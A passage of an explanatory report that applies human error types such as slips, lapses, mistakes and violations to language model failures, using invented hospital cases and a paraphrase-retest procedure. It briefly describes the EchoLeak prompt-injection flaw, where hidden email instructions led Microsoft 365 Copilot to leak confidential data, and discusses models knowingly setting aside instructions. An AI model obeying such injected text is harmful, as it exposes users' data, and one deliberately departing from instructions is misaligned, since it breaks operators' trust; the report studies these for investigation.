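# How to Sort Language Model Failures by Type of Error

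## Slips, lapses and mistakes in people, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and carry out long tasks, and the results are sometimes wrong. For example, an answer may cite a court case that never happened, or a report may follow the requested format for ten pages and abandon it on the eleventh. People usually call much of this "hallucination", a broad term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Because the term describes only how the output looks to a reader who knows better, it doesn't help identify the cause or the fix.

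Psychologists and engineers who studied human error sorted it by where things went wrong between an intention and its result. Their main types are slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Whether these types also fit language models needs testing, which requires knowing what the types meant for people and how a model produces an answer.

### Three accounts of human error

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) set out to explain errors such as pouring orange juice into a coffee cup or throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend.

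Norman's explanation starts from the schema, an organised unit of memory that can direct a stretch of behaviour. An intention is a high-level schema that activates lower ones for the parts of the action. Each lower schema runs when its trigger conditions are met, either in the world or in the action so far. A strongly activated schema can run even when the conditions match poorly. Norman gives the example of driving from the university to the fish store, a route that differs from his route home by little more than one unusual turn. If the schema for that turn is not active enough when he reaches the junction, he continues on the familiar route and arrives "home, fishless". He calls this a capture error, because a well-learned habit has replaced the intended action.

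Norman's term "slip" covers forgotten steps, such as leaving the water out of the coffee maker, which later writers classify separately as lapses. He deliberately excluded bad decisions and faulty problem solving. He thought that most slips have several causes at once.

Jens Rasmussen came to the subject after designing a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studying how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, and the person usually cannot describe how it works. In rule-based behaviour, a person in a familiar situation follows a stored procedure and can normally report it. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored procedure applies, so the person has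 to form a goal, work out how the system functions and test plans mentally or in practice.

People find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning from knowledge. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony from the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge based on the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. The crew had no procedure for what was happening, but another operator said that they had been trying to determine which procedure to follow.

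The British psychologist James Reason joined the two lines of work in his 1990 Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS). According to *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017), skill-level errors in GEMS happen when people know how to do a task and intend to do it correctly, but their attention fails. Mistakes occur at the two higher levels. At the rule level, the person applies a rule wrongly or has an inadequate plan. At the knowledge level, the person lacks the knowledge to form a proper plan.

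Mistakes are also harder to notice than slips. Someone who slips can see that the action differs from what they intended, but a mistaken action goes as intended. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been, so a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time and still be debated after it is found.

Erik Hollnagel's 1993 alternative to GEMS classifies errors by what an observer can see, such as an omitted action, a repeated one or one out of place. Bolton compares Hollnagel's scheme to phenotype, the visible form, and GEMS to genotype, the underlying cause, and finds the finer subdivisions of slips in GEMS fuzzy. Hollnagel's categories are clearer, but they do not identify the cause. An omission, for example, may come from a bad plan, a forgotten intention or a distraction in mid-action.

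### Reason's questions, and a nurse with a drug to give

Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sets out the classification as a series of questions, to ask in this order:

1. Was there a prior intention to act? If not, the event was an involuntary action and does not count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, it was a slip or a lapse.
3. Did the actions achieve what the person wanted? If not, it was probably a mistake, and the fault lies in the plan.

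Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The nurse reads the chart correctly and means to take the amoxicillin, but picks up the box next to it. This is a slip, because the nurse had the right plan and the necessary knowledge but carried out the wrong action. If the phone rings instead and the nurse forgets to give the dose, this is a lapse, because the plan was right but the nurse forgot a step.

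In a mistake, the nurse does what he or she meant to do. In a rule-based mistake, the nurse applies a familiar rule to a case where it does not hold. For example, the nurse may assume that a patient without a red allergy band has no allergies, which has been true for years, but this patient arrived an hour ago and has no band yet. In a knowledge-based mistake, the situation is new and the nurse's understanding of it is incomplete. For example, the nurse may know about the patient's penicillin allergy but have never handled amoxicillin and not know that it is a penicillin.

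Finally, the nurse may know that hospital policy requires a check of name and date of birth, but check only the name because the queue is long. This is a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule that the person understands. Reason's three questions may not catch it, since the action was intentional and the right patient may well have got the right drug. We also need to ask whether the person knew the rule and chose not to follow it. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason traces his interest in the distinction to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, where operators shut down safety systems one after another to finish a test.

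The amoxicillin case is realistic. In a US study by Amster and colleagues (2015), which the review *Evaluating Eye Tracking Technology in Nursing Education* covers, 40% of nursing students gave a drug to which the patient was allergic. They did so mainly because they lacked knowledge, for instance that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The students who caught the problem and those who missed it had similar eye movements, so an observer could not have told from where they looked who was about to make the error.

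In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, Keers, Plácido and colleagues (2018) show how badly the visible result of an error can mislead. They interviewed 20 nurses at an English hospital about 26 real errors and near misses, and sorted them using Reason's types: 13 slips, three lapses, four knowledge-based mistakes, one rule-based mistake and one violation. They could not sort the other four because another member of staff had played the larger part. In one slip, a busy nurse saw "codeine" on the chart and gave co-codamol, which the patient had been taking until shortly before.

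Four of the 26 cases involved a wrong dose. Two were slips, one was a rule-based mistake and one was a knowledge-based mistake. Of the five cases in which a drug went to the wrong patient, one was a lapse, one was a violation, and the researchers could not classify the other three. An incident log that recorded only "wrong dose" or "wrong patient" would have missed these differences. Keers and colleagues chose interviews because observation cannot capture intention. However, the sample is small, and interviews record what people remember intending, which hindsight may have altered.

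### Why the types mattered

Aronson (2009) explains in *Medication errors* that we need to classify errors to find ways of preventing them. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses. They happen when people do tasks so well practised that they no longer need to concentrate.

HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) describes an experienced tanker driver who had almost finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a telephone rang nearby. He closed the valves, took the call, came back and drove off with the hose still attached, spilling about a tonne of liquid. Training on hoses would not have helped him. A device that stops a connected tanker from driving away would have prevented the spill, but the installation did not have one. For lapses, HSE also recommends simple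 reminders, such as a half-completed checklist left where the worker will see it.

The same guidance also describes an operator who expected a certain tank to take about 30 minutes to fill, not knowing that someone had fitted a wider pipe. When the high-level alarms went off, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed. He was paying attention but lacked the right information, so the remedies for mistakes are training and better information. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish regulator HSA, adds drills for rare emergencies and diagnostic aids such as flowcharts.

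Violations need different remedies. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some shackles were so short that they could be coupled only when the buffers were compressed, so shunters could not couple those wagons without breaking the rule. Reason concludes that workable procedures matter more than stiffer penalties. HSA also lists closer supervision and explaining the reasons behind a rule.

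On the nurse's ward, this would mean moving the look-alike boxes apart, keeping a visible list of the doses still due, teaching which drugs are penicillins, and finding out why staff don't have time to ask patients for their date of birth. Each fix would do almost nothing to prevent the other errors.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. HSE's 1999 guidance counts an omitted step as a slip, while its web page on human failure gives a forgotten step as the typical lapse. The same page cautions that some errors do not fit a single category and may need several measures at once, and that people often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations. The accidents HSE describes illustrate how to match remedies to types of error, but they cannot show how well this works.

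Reason had a more basic reservation about classifying errors by intention. He had "initially favoured" this approach as a psychologist interested in mental processes, but came to believe that the situation matters as much as, and perhaps more than, what goes on in the person's head. When people answer a series of questions with oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and are then asked what the white of an egg is called, the vast majority say "yolk". They know the right answer and would probably have given it without the earlier questions. Calling the error a "slip" attributes it to the person and leaves out the effect of the rhymes.

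He explains nearly all the types with one principle, which he calls under-specification. When attention, memory or knowledge doesn't determine what to do next, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. The habit persists because that response is often right.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At its core is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters. Given a stretch of text, the function assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

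p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the "temperature", a setting that the model's operator can often choose. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and starts again. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. The less likely token is still drawn sometimes, and the rest of the text then has to continue from it. So the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

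The information behind an answer can come from the model's parameters or from its context. Developers set the parameters during training, at first by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. Many facts leave a trace in the parameters this way, but nobody can look one up there as in a database. The context is the text the model has to work from at that moment: the instructions, the question, any documents or search results, and everything it has generated so far. A user can change the context at will, while the parameters normally stay fixed when the model is in use. When an answer is wrong, an investigator who has the full context can read it and check whether the right answer was there, but has to infer what the parameters hold from the model's behaviour or from measurements of its internal activity.

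A model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant because it may, for example, continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. Post-training affects how well a model follows instructions and how readily it abstains, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Training favours guessing over abstaining when a correct answer earns one point and wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average.

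Many current models also generate thinking, which is text that works through a problem before the final answer. This text becomes part of the context, so the answer can build on it, including any errors. Thinking may not be the intention in Reason's questions, even though it often looks like a plan, because a model can produce plausible reasoning that does not reflect what led to its answer.

### Three wrong answers

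Picture a hospital whose staff use a language model. The following cases are invented, and many people would call all of them hallucinations.

A doctor pastes a letter that gives a dose of 0.5 milligrams into a language model and asks for a summary. The summary is clear and accurate, except that it gives the dose as 5 milligrams. When the doctor runs the request again, the dose is correct.

A pharmacist asks a language model who first described a rare side effect of an old drug. The model gives an author, journal, year and page numbers for an article that doesn't exist. On a second try, it gives a different author and year just as confidently.

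A nurse asks a language model whether a patient with a penicillin allergy can take Augmentin, which contains a penicillin. The model answers yes, and answers yes again when the nurse rephrases the question. When asked for a treatment plan, it includes Augmentin and gives the false reason that the drug contains no penicillin. The University of Leeds uses the case of a prescriber not knowing that Augmentin contains penicillin as a teaching example of a knowledge-based mistake.

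## Turning the human error types into tests for a model

The three hospital cases suggest an obvious way to apply the human error types to language models. The summary with the wrong dose looks like a slip, because the letter contained the right figure and the model wrote a different one. The invented journal article looks like a lapse, because the model failed to recall the real source. The answer about Augmentin looks like a knowledge-based mistake, because the model misunderstood the drug. In general, this mapping pairs slips with failures to follow instructions, lapses with confabulation, and knowledge-based mistakes with false beliefs.

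Each pair in the mapping joins two things that differ in meaning, so the remedies for human errors don't automatically apply to models. These differences determine what an investigator has to test.

### An instruction failure is a result, not a cause

Suppose a user gives a model a long case report and asks for a summary without patients' names, and the summary contains one. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell which of four types of error occurred. The model may have followed the instruction everywhere else and produced one name anyway, which resembles a slip. The instruction may have come forty pages earlier and had no effect by the last paragraph, which resembles a lapse. The model may have thought "patients" excluded a man who had already left hospital, which is a mistake. Or the rule on names may have conflicted with a second instruction, to quote the conclusion in full, and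 the model's thinking may show that it noticed the conflict and chose to quote, which would be the closest to a violation.

A person can also leave out a step for many different reasons. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason argues that this is why omissions are the most common human error.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes language model agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) playing poker. The agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning and the rule they had to follow. The rule was to fold if that chance was below the pot odds (the price of staying in, as a share of the resulting pot), raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, the estimated chance was 0.42 and the pot odds were 0.167, so the rule required a raise. The agent restated the rule correctly but decided not to raise, citing "marginal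 strength".

Misapplied rules of this kind made up 33.4% of the errors by Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but only 8.4% of those by a second model. Another 37.8% of Haiku's errors began with a badly wrong estimate of the chance of winning, and the rest were borderline hands. So even within one game, the mix of causes behind wrong moves differs between models.

The poker error is hard to classify. The paper treats it as an invalid inference and explicitly not as an execution error. Reason counts failing to apply a good rule as a rule-based mistake. In this report's terminology it is an execution error, because the agent had both the rule and adequate inputs. These classifications differ because "the plan" can mean either the rule or the decision the agent derived from it. We can ask people what they meant to do, but for a model the investigator has to choose a fixed point of comparison.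 The instruction someone gave is the best candidate because it's on record.

Some of the human error types are easier to apply to robots. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) illustrates the types with models that turn camera images and written commands into movement. A robot that carries out the wrong task makes a mistake, one that never leaves its starting pose has a lapse, and one that fails to grasp the object makes a slip. The slip label is convincing because an observer can watch the gripper go to the right object and miss. The lapse label is less convincing because a robot that stands still may never have formed a plan to lose.

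### A lapse leaves a gap, and a confabulation fills it

In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017), the philosopher Sven Bernecker divides memory errors into omissions, such as forgetting, and commissions, such as confabulation. The nurse's forgotten dose was an omission, and the invented source given to the pharmacist who asked for one was a commission.

People can often tell that something is missing. Reason describes the embarrassment of introducing someone whose name you have forgotten ("this is – er"), and the tip-of-the-tongue state of knowing that you know a word but being unable to produce it. The closest counterpart in a model is an abstention, or a list with an item missing. An invented citation involves two events, because the model fails to produce the right source and also generates specific content in its place.

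The two events have different remedies. Pasting the right article into the context closes the gap. Training a model to say "I don't know" stops it from filling the gap but doesn't close it. An investigator who treats both events as a single lapse will probably consider only reminders.

A lapse also requires that the person once had the item in memory, which may not be true of a model. If a model never learned who first described a side effect, its error is comparable to human ignorance. The error resembles what Reason calls a retrieval failure only if the model has stored the fact but fails to produce it.

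### A repeated falsehood resembles a bad rule

People make knowledge-based mistakes while improvising in a new situation, "on the hoof" as Reason puts it. A model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question is not improvising, so its error is not a knowledge-based mistake in this sense.

His category of rule-based mistakes, which take three forms, fits better. A person may misapply a good rule, as when a doctor in a flu epidemic takes a child's fever for flu and misses meningitis. A person may fail to apply a good rule. Or the rule itself may be bad. A technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. A popular falsehood that occurs often in the training text is something like that habit, because it is wrong but well practised and comes out the same way each time.

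The fit is still imperfect, because a rule states what to do under some condition, whereas "Augmentin contains no penicillin" is a claim about a drug. A model could also lack the fact, like a prescriber who has never learned what Augmentin contains. This difference affects the remedy. A missing fact needs to be supplied, but a false claim the model has learned may still influence its answers after someone supplies the correct fact. It therefore seems better to keep "false belief" as a separate label and leave open which human error type it resembles in a given case.

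*A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) also adapts Reason's scheme, applying it to models that sort texts into categories for researchers. It keeps his idea that errors arise at different levels, but replaces his skill, rule and knowledge levels with layers for knowledge, reasoning and complexity. Its stated aim is to suit AI systems in specialised tasks, not to mirror human cognition.

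### Substitutes for intention, memory and belief

Spreadsheet researchers had a similar problem. They wanted to sort errors by Reason's types but usually had only the finished file. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) points out that planning and memory errors happen "off the spreadsheet" and probably leave few traces in it, and that even slips may leave none. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) adds that someone would first have to establish whether the types can be applied reliably to finished spreadsheets.

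A model's answer is also a finished product, and reading it more carefully doesn't help much. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people judge answers from several models over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and groundedness (whether a source supports the claim). As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

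So an investigator has to replace the mental terms in Reason's questions with things they can check. In place of intention, they can use the user's instruction and the model's restatement of it. If the restatement is wrong, the error began with understanding the instruction, and if it is right but the output still departs from it, the error came later. However, a correct restatement shows only that the model could produce the instruction when asked, not that the instruction had any influence at the moment of failure. Asking for the restatement in advance, as in the poker experiment, gets closer to that moment, but it also reminds the model of the instruction and may prevent the failure.

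Memory becomes the question of whether the needed information was in the context or had to come from the parameters.

Belief is the hardest of these to replace with a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests attributing beliefs to a model on pragmatic grounds, by taking what philosophers call the intentional stance. This means treating the model as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and seeing whether that predicts what it does. The paper also warns that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals do, and that models readily play a role suggested by how a situation is described. One confident statement is therefore weak evidence of a belief. A false claim counts here as a false belief only if the model makes it consistently when the question is reworded and also relies on it in a task that does not mention it,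 as in the treatment plan that included Augmentin.

Different measures of a model's confidence can conflict, so relying on one as a shortcut is risky. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through conversations in which the user kept replying to its answers. The confidence the model expressed in words fell, even where its accuracy was steady or rising. The probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose over the same turns. Scores from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activity, rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that became right. The probability the model assigned to its answer being true hardly moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. An investigator who used only one of these measures could report that the model had become more confident, less confident or neither.

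A model is easier to investigate than a nurse in one respect. Keers and colleagues had to rely on nurses' memories of events that nobody could repeat. An investigator who has a model's full context and settings can rerun it from the same point as often as necessary, changing one thing at a time.

### The order of the tests

The procedure below starts with an answer that someone has checked and found wrong. The tests that are easiest to run come first. A failure can have more than one label, because some labels describe what was missing and others describe how the model responded to the gap.

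1. Read the full context. If the instructions were unclear or contradictory, or a document contained the error that the model repeated, label the case an input fault and correct the input.
2. Run the same request several times, then reword it without adding information. If some version brings the right answer, label it a recoverable error. If none does and the answers stay confident, label it a persistent error.
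3. If the context held everything the task required, go to step 6. Otherwise, for a persistent error, look for the missing fact by other routes, such as a hint or extra room for thinking. If the fact surfaces, label the case a recall failure. If it doesn't, label it an encoding failure for the time being.
4. Compare the wrong answers with one another. If the names, dates or figures keep changing, label the case a confabulation. If the same wrong claim returns each time, treat it as a possible false belief.
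5. Set a task whose result depends on that claim, without mentioning the claim. If the model relies on it, label the case a false belief. If the result fits the truth instead, the model has stated something that it doesn't use, and the next thing to look for is pressure from the user or a role that the context invited.
6. Where the context was complete, have the model restate the instruction and attempt the failed step on its own.
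   - If it restates the instruction wrongly, label the case a mistake.
   - If it restates the instruction correctly and manages the step alone, label the case an execution error: a slip if the model did the wrong thing, a lapse if it left the step out.
   - If it cannot do the step even alone, the cause is a missing skill or fact, not execution.
   - If its thinking acknowledged the instruction and set it aside, label the case a possible violation.
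7. If the results still fit two causes, and the model's internal activity is open to inspection, compare that activity with cases whose cause is known.

By this procedure, the doctor's summary is probably a slip, since the letter gave the dose and a second run got it right. Reason himself illustrates slips with a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. The pharmacist's citation counts as confabulation because the details changed, but someone would have to try step 3 to find out whether the true source is stored in the model's parameters. The nurse's answer meets both conditions for a false belief.

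Several of these results are less certain than they look. A model that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so an occasional correct answer in step 2 doesn't prove that the model has the fact. Bernecker discusses a similar case in humans, a patient who has no access to the facts of his own life but happens to give his age correctly. Bernecker still counts this as confabulation, because a causal link to the earlier experience or belief is what makes something a memory. With a model, the best substitute for tracing that link is to check whether it answers correctly more often than chance.

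The label of persistent error has a different weakness, which Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out about their own version of the test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* Trying more wordings can turn an error that seemed beyond correction into a recoverable one, but it can't turn a recoverable error into a persistent one. Step 4 can also mislead, because a model with no information may return the same guess every time if one name is much more common than the alternatives, and this will look like a settled false claim.

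### Other ways to divide the same failures

Most published schemes use other labels. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, treats two divisions as fundamental. The first is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the model received, and extrinsic ones, which add something that isn't in it. Suppose an article says that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error, and one that gives a price the article never mentions contains an extrinsic error. The second division is between faithfulness (agreement with the input) and factuality (agreement with the world).

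Definitions of "extrinsic" vary. Kim and colleagues describe an older usage in which it means information that nobody can verify from the source, so a correct price would count. Cossio uses it to mean content that conflicts with reality or with the training data, which would exclude a correct price.

Two more pairs concern which facts the model has stored. One separates ignorance, where the model lacks the fact, from error, where it has the fact but answers wrongly. The other, from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), separates encoding failures, where the fact was never stored, from recall failures, where the fact is stored but the model doesn't produce it when asked.

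| Labels | What they compare | How to assign them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic / extrinsic (Cossio) | The answer and the supplied text | Read both | Why the model departed from the text |
| Faithfulness / factuality (Cossio) | The answer and the input, or the answer and the world | Read the input and check the facts | Whether the model had the right information |
| Ignorance / error | The answer and what the model can show that it knows | Question the model in other ways | Whether recall, wording or execution went wrong |
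| Encoding / recall (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*) | What the parameters hold and what the model produces | Try several routes to the same fact | What the model puts in the place of a missing fact |
| Semantic illusion / confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | Answers to equivalent versions of one question | Reword the question and repeat it | Whether a persistent error is a guess or a learned falsehood |

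The doctor's wrong dose is intrinsic and unfaithful, but those labels don't show whether the model misread the figure, miscopied it or converted it for some reason. They can still save time, because an investigator can assign them without running the model and use them to decide whether to start with the supplied document or an outside reference. But they describe only what an observer can see, which was Hollnagel's question, and leave Reason's question about where things went wrong unanswered.

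More than one of these labels can also apply to the same output. A summary of a false article can be faithful but unfactual. If a model fails to recall a fact when a question is worded one way but answers correctly when it is worded another way, the failure is an "error" rather than "ignorance", and it is also a semantic illusion. Someone comparing two published error rates needs to know which of these divisions each study used.

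### Three meanings of "confabulation"

Clinicians use the word "confabulation" for a symptom of memory disorders. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with damage to the front of his brain, who says correctly that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says, falsely, that they are adopted. Without intending to deceive anyone, Henry fills the gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible given what he does remember, then defends the result with a second invention.

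Confabulation takes more than a gap in memory. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that patients who confabulate don't do so everywhere their memory fails. When asked what they did on 13 March 1985, they can say "I don't know", as healthy people do. Similarly, a model that lacks a fact may abstain or invent an answer, and the missing fact alone doesn't explain which it does.

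In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names G12D. Their detector measures how much the meaning of the answers varies from sample to sample. They deliberately exclude consistent errors learned from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

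Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that persists through every tested change of wording, instruction and sampling settings while the model expresses no doubt. If some change produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They took that name from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah.

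The two technical meanings of "confabulation" are nearly opposite. Farquhar and colleagues count the changing answers about sotorasib as a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues call them a semantic illusion because the right answer appears among them. Kim and colleagues count the nurse's stable error about Augmentin as a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues exclude it. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the difference can't be explained by two groups being unaware of each other. Both definitions cover answers that change every time and are never right, such as the pharmacist's citation. Outside that overlap, a detector that works well on one kind of "confabulation" may be of little use on the other.

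This report uses the term for a specific, confident answer that a model makes up when it lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it, which is closest to the clinical meaning. Variation between samples is evidence that the model made up the answer, but it isn't part of the definition. The field hasn't settled on a term. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

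### Do the types require a mind?

Some philosophers object to describing a language model's failures as errors at all. They argue that a model is designed to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. They therefore call its false statements "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true, rather than lies or hallucinations. On this view, the same process produces the true answers, also without regard for truth. The category of slips would not apply to a system without intentions either, because a slip is a departure from an intention.

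The objection is a fair warning against reading a purpose into fluent text, but the design of the system can't establish that it holds for every false answer. Post-training can reward correct answers, and researchers can try to measure whether a given model's statements depend on what it holds true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index for this. A value near 1 means that the model's claims are largely independent of its internal beliefs. The value is low when the claims closely follow those beliefs or systematically contradict them. The index is meant to separate honest mistakes, where the model repeats something inaccurate that it holds true, from answers given regardless of what it holds true. However, it requires a measure of belief, and the disagreement between measures in *Not One Belief* suggests that the result may depend on which one the researcher picks.

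Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) answer the objection differently in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a guide to investigating cases in which AI agents cause harm. The guide draws on methods that aviation and other industries use for accidents. Investigators using it look for causes in the system (such as its training data), in the context (such as a malicious web page) and in what the researchers call cognitive errors, which are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

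Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It may overlook existing code and plan a duplicate. It may misunderstand what a subscription is and write nothing to bill customers each month. It may decide to build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists. Or it may carry out a sound plan but leave out the code that handles errors. The researchers call cognitive errors "an analytic category" and say that such labels describe observable flaws in behaviour and suggest hypotheses about them, "without implying a human-like mental state".

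This reply justifies using the types as hypotheses. "Slip" can mean that the model had the instruction and could do the step but did something else, and an investigator can check all of that without settling whether the model intended anything. But the reply doesn't show that the hypotheses are true, or that a model works through separate stages of observing, understanding, deciding and acting. The labels are useful only if they predict which remedy works, so there would be little reason to distinguish slips from false beliefs if both responded equally well to the same fix.

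One of their cases, EchoLeak, shows how hard this can be. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues offer two cognitive explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. In human terms, the first would be a mistake and the second closer to a violation. The public record was not enough to tell which happened, and they say investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of its defences.

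The incident also had other causes. Copilot's filters missed the malicious text, and an outsider could place that text where the assistant would read it. Microsoft could work on either problem without knowing which cognitive explanation was right, so developers need not classify an error before they start a repair. This supports Reason's later emphasis on the situation.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise a different doubt in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They write that people's errors cluster at the edges of what they know, come and go with tiredness and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A language model's errors come at seemingly random times and with full confidence. They add that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Reason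 held that human error takes recurrent, predictable forms. If models' errors had no pattern, types borrowed from human error would be of little use in describing them.

Their essay illustrates the even spread of errors but doesn't measure it, and some evidence contradicts the claim about ignorance. When Kim and colleagues told two small models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of wrong answers that were both confident and beyond correction fell from 36% to 4%. Most of those answers became expressions of uncertainty. Schneier and Sanders themselves list error patterns that resemble human ones. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, as they do in opinion polls. Some models lose track of the middle of long documents. Models also tend to guess well-known places such as "America" when the question is about a more exotic one, much like Reason's idea that an under-specified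 mind falls back on what is frequent and familiar.

One part of their objection still holds: the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to the type of error a model has made. When an experienced nurse gets a simple calculation wrong, colleagues can reasonably assume a slip because they know she can do the sum. A model that handles hard calculations may still be unable to do one that looks easy, so its failure should be called a slip only after it has done the failed step in isolation.

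## Asking the question again in other words

Once an investigator has ruled out a faulty input, the easiest way to learn more about a wrong answer is to ask the same question again in different words. The error is recoverable if some rewording gets the right answer, and persistent if none does. If it is recoverable, the model probably had the fact all along. The test takes about ten extra questions and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the result depends on how many wordings the investigator tries, whether the prompt lets the model admit uncertainty, and how strict the marking is.

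### Running the test

Kim and colleagues recommend a version that is small enough for everyday use. For the nurse's question about Augmentin, it would go roughly like this:

1. Write about ten paraphrases that keep the meaning and add no hints. "Is Augmentin safe for someone allergic to penicillin?" is fine. "Is Augmentin, which contains amoxicillin, safe for someone allergic to penicillin?" is not, because it supplies part of the missing fact.
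2. Put each paraphrase to the model in a fresh conversation, at a low temperature or with greedy decoding, which means always taking the highest-scoring token.
3. Mark each answer as right, wrong or openly uncertain, going by its meaning.
4. Give the question one label. A single right answer makes the error recoverable. If no answer is right but at least one is uncertain, the label is expressed uncertainty. If every answer is wrong and confident, the error is persistent.
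5. Over a batch of questions, work out the labels again from the first two paraphrases only, then the first four, and so on. If the share of persistent errors is still falling at ten, write more paraphrases.

A language model can write the paraphrases. *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023) gives an instruction to reword the question without changing its meaning or answering it. A second instruction has a model compare each paraphrase with the original and flag any with a different meaning.

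It is worth checking that paraphrases keep the question's meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models as paraphrase writers. The small Qwen2.5-3B kept the meaning only 65% of the time. Qwen3-8B kept it 99% of the time, but only 5% of its paraphrases counted as highly varied, and near copies of a question test very little. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures, keeping the meaning 96% of the time, with 55% of its paraphrases counted as highly varied.

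The low temperature is meant to separate the effect of the wording from randomness in sampling. Little seems to be lost by using it: when Kim and colleagues varied the decoding settings, the labels on Llama's answers agreed 85% of the time, even though the text matched only 34% of the time.

Marking is easier to get wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 a science test using 12 instruction templates. Under a rigid automatic scoring rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged the answers by meaning, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. In the rewording test, a rigid scoring rule would reject correct answers in an unexpected form, making recoverable errors look persistent.

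Hua and colleagues conclude that models are much less sensitive to prompts than people had thought. For 88% of the factual questions in one sample, human annotators gave the same verdict under all 12 prompt templates. However, the templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question, so this result provides little evidence about what happens when someone rewords the question.

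Why ten paraphrases, and not two or three? For a typical recoverable error, most rewordings fail too. In Kim and colleagues' data, the median recoverable question got a right answer on 17% of its paraphrases with one model and 13% with the other. If each wording has a chance r of working, and the wordings are independent, then n of them will produce at least one right answer with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

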